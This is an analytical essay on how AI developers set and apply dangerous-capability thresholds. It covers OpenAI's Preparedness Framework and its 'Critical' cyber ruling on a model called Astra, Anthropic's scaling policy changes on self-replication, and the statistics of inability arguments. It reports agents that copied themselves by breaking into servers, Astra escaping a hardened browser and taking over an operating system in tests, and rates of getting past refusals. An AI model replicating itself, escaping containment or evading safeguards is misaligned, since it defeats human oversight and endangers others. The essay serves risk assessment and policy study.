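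Plausibility is the easiest of the five criteria to satisfy. OpenAI asks only whether somebody can identify a causal pathway from the capability to the harm, and it doesn't attach a probability to that pathway. Yudkowsky's story about diamond nanomachines describes such a pathway, so it passes on a literal reading. But it fails on measurability, because nobody can write a test that tracks progress towards a machine whose parts don't exist. Measurability therefore excludes more risks than plausibility does, and it favours capabilities with working components. That is sensible for a testing programme, but a likely risk can fail the criterion because the tests are immature.

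OpenAI puts some risks that do not meet the criteria into "research categories", which it studies but does not track in the same way. It moved self-replication there in April 2025, saying that its account of how replication would cause harm was not yet mature enough.

The category covers only agents that cause severe harm without using capabilities tracked elsewhere. Palisade's agents copied themselves by breaking into servers, which is a cybersecurity skill, so they seem to fall outside it. But OpenAI's main cybersecurity threshold requires much more than breaking into deliberately vulnerable servers. A capability that combines skills from two categories can therefore meet the criteria of neither.

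Precedent also affects when safeguards are required. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it significantly increases an existing kind of risk, and must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. It rates a model "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent", and must then have the safeguards in place during development. A lack of precedent lowers the prior on a claim, but if tests suggest the claim is true, that lack is a reason for more caution, because nobody has practised defending against the threat.

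### From missing proof to "Critical"

In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks, as High in biology. OpenAI defines that threshold as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this.

The evidence was mixed. SecureBio gave the agent 15 virology questions that OpenAI's earlier model o3 usually got wrong, and the agent also got those wrong. On ten questions that required thorough literature searches, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought the agent could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but it still gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

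OpenAI argued that its previous models were already "on the cusp" of the threshold, and that a series of small improvements could take a model across it even if each looked minor. If each of five releases made a novice 1.3 times as likely to succeed, all five together would make success 3.7 times as likely, although no single release would look alarming compared with the one before.

Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, confirmed to Fortune (2025) that the company had switched on the safeguards without definitive evidence. The safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging others for expert review. OpenAI used almost the same wording for GPT-5. The later laboratory trial found no large benefit to novices from mid-2025 models. This does not show that the decision was a mistake, because a precaution can be worthwhile even when the danger is unlikely.

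The language became stronger with Astra, the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability in cybersecurity. It immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

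Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model did meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user account.

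This is strong evidence of an end-to-end capability, but not quite of the one the threshold describes. A model is Critical if, with no human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many" well-protected systems that matter in the real world, or if it can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. The published examples cover one browser and one operating system, and OpenAI has not defined "many". OpenAI seems to have chosen caution, which is right when the evidence is this close.

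OpenAI was less strict about what had to follow once it treated a model as Critical. Its framework requires it to halt development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but on 18 August 2026 its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the revision as future work. By then, the company had paused some training for two weeks and added monitoring that used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It released Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

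*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, objected that the framework mostly leaves out how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. This matters for Astra, which refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent and refusals were the only protection, someone who tried ten times would still have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI has other layers of protection, including classifiers and account monitoring, but the framework does not set a maximum failure rate for all its safeguards combined.

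### Replication in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, made self-replication a threshold. A model that showed early signs of it, defined as a 50% success rate across a list of tasks, would need stricter protection against theft and misuse. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this threshold with a checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

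Anthropic described the checkpoint as a step towards automated AI research and other capabilities that might deserve similar attention, such as replication. The company aimed to have the stricter security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached the checkpoint. A good argument for this approach is that replication and automated research share many components, so one test can warn of both. Critics objected that Anthropic had not explained why replication now mattered less, and that it had replaced a duty to act with a promise to look more closely.

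The next major revision, version 3.0 of February 2026, loosened the policy further. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, relies on a safety roadmap and on risk reports with external review, and replication no longer triggers stricter safeguards.

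When it explained the rewrite, Anthropic pointed out that the risks had changed quickly. Language models were essentially chat interfaces in 2023, and now they browse the web, run code and carry out many steps without help. These abilities are a good reason to revise the tests, but they don't justify giving less weight to the risk of replication, because they made it easier to demonstrate. The AI Security Institute's measure of replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, and Palisade's agents completed the whole task in 2026.

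A company could become more confident that models can replicate and less worried about it without contradicting itself, for example because it thinks its weights are too well guarded to steal or that the copies would do little harm. But those are separate claims about security and consequences, and each needs its own evidence. A threshold for Claude also would not address the small open-weight models in Anthropic's study of cheap devices.

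### Showing that a model can't do something

One working exploit can show that a model has a capability, but to show that it lacks one, a developer must make an inability argument. The developer claims that the model is safe because it cannot perform the dangerous task, and offers the model's failures on tests as evidence.

Anthropic's checkpoint made one such argument easy to make. If a model could not do software tasks of two to eight hours, the company considered that enough to rule out the model having reached its threshold for automated AI research, because the model lacked a necessary component. This argument is strong, but it no longer applies once a model passes the checkpoint, and the developer then has to test for the dangerous capability more directly.

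How much a failed test proves depends on the test's detection rate, the share of capable models that it would catch. Suppose a test also gives a false alarm on 10% of incapable models. If a model does not set off the alarm, the chance that it is capable anyway is:

| Detection rate | Prior of 30% | Prior of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19% | 56% |
| 80% | 9% | 34% |
| 95% | 2% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

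The prior probability that a model has a dangerous capability usually rises from one model to the next, so a test that was good enough to justify releasing an early model can be inadequate for a later one. If the test detects the capability 80% of the time in both, a clean result leaves a 9% chance that the early model has it and a 34% chance that the later one does.

The theoretical model in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) distinguishes two ways testing can fail: biased estimates of the danger, and delay in detecting that an AI model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI partly allows for bias by treating every test result as a lower bound, since better tools may bring out more ability later. Delay is harder to allow for when models can improve quickly. In Palisade's test, end-to-end success rose from 16% to 81% in three months between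 two Claude models.

Some thresholds include a delay. OpenAI counts self-improvement as Critical if a research agent is superhuman, or if a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and this continues for several months. The second condition is fairly easy to verify, but only after months of acceleration.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. An inability argument, which says that a model lacks a dangerous capability, might need five claims to hold: the testers listed the right tasks, the tasks resemble the real ones, the scaffold was good enough, the model tried, and nothing important changed afterwards. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, there is a 77% chance that all five are. The remaining 23% is the chance that the argument fails, not the chance that the model is dangerous. *Assessing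 confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through an inability argument about cyber misuse and finds that confidence in it is difficult to quantify, although trying to do so could improve the argument.

OpenAI has moved towards this approach since the Hugging Face incident. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release.

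The Greek outlet InfoCom reports that on 1 December OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that all companies be required to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses a set capability threshold. They left open who would enforce this. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A threshold based on perplexity alone might therefore not detect a large gain in hacking ability from better reasoning or a better scaffold.

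### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Marginal risk is the harm a model adds to what people could already do without it, so its size depends on the baseline chosen. For its biology threshold, OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The fixed date prevents the accumulation problem that worried OpenAI about ChatGPT agent, because earlier language models are not added to the baseline as they are released.

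When choosing safeguards, however, OpenAI may lower its requirements if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other company.

The reasoning is sound when one company uses it but can fail when two do. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious attack is 12% if two companies both leave their models unprotected, 10% if only one does, and 1% if neither does. While its rival's model is unprotected, each company's own safeguards reduce the risk by only two percentage points, even though safeguards at both companies would reduce it by eleven. OpenAI's last condition helps a little, but a company that is always slightly more careful than a careless rival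 may still have inadequate safeguards.

A marginal-risk argument also has to address the capability in question. Mythos's marginal risk was much smaller for finding flaws than for writing exploits.

### Models "similarly safe" to an earlier one

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses a reference class to decide when outside testing is required. Signatories must normally have independent outside evaluators test their most capable models. They can skip this for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model.

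The reference model must have passed the code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared. The company must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must not open up materially different ways of causing harm, and it must score at most negligibly higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks. There must also be no known difference in its design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk.

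Companies have applied similar reasoning to their own models. When OpenAI compresses or fine-tunes a model that is below the High threshold, it ordinarily requires no new safety measures unless it has reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep its existing safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from every threshold.

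This is a good use of a reference class because the cases resemble each other far more closely than AI resembles earlier inventions. Without it, evaluators would spend their time testing near-copies. But the comparison can still fail in several ways.

A lightweight benchmark that tests single steps might not reliably distinguish a model that succeeds at 95% of steps from one that succeeds at 97%, even though the first would complete 36% of 20-step tasks and the second 54%. The benchmarks may also leave out the handovers between steps, where many of Palisade's runs failed.

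The reference model might never have been safe. A model that predates the code can qualify as a reference without the full assessment, and then the main evidence of its safety is that nobody has noticed serious harm. Even a sound assessment can go out of date if criminals develop better scaffolds for using models of that kind. The reference model and the new model would then both be more dangerous than the assessment found, and comparing them would not reveal it.

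### The same 5% and two decisions

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% probability that its new model has a dangerous capability. If it does, releasing it without safeguards would cause $1 billion of harm on average. A filter that blocks dangerous requests costs $20 million and prevents 80% of the harm. Delaying the release until the danger has passed costs $200 million and prevents all of it.

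Under the cost-loss rule, the filter is worthwhile at any probability above 2.5%, and halting is better than doing nothing only above 20%. The developer still estimates the probability at 5%, so it should install the filter and release the model. These numbers are invented, and changing them can reverse the decision. The table gives the expected total cost of each choice, in millions of dollars.

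| Assumption changed | Do nothing | Filter | Halt | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 30 | 200 | Filter |
| Average harm is $20 billion | 1,000 | 220 | 200 | Halt |
| Filter prevents only 30% of the harm | 50 | 55 | 200 | Do nothing |
| Probability is 95% | 950 | 210 | 200 | Halt |
| Average harm is $20 billion, but rivals' models would cause 90% of it anyway | 1,000 | 940 | 1,100 | Filter |

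People could agree on the 5% and on the worst case but still disagree about halting, because they disagree about how likely a capable model is to cause that worst case. For a $200 billion catastrophe, the average harm from a capable model is $1 billion if the chance is 1 in 200 and $20 billion if it is 1 in 10. That chance depends on who would try to misuse the model and whether they would succeed, which capability tests don't measure.

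In the original example, halting would be the best choice if it cost less than $30 million. A pause of a few weeks might cost that little. It would not remove the danger by itself, but it would give the developer time to replace the 5% with a better estimate, as OpenAI did with Astra in August.

The developer also pays for the delay, while most of the harm would fall on other people. If the developer expected to bear only a tenth of the $1 billion, the filter would cost it $20 million and save it an average of $4 million, giving it a financial reason not to add the filter. This is a strong argument for letting someone else decide how much evidence of safety a release requires.
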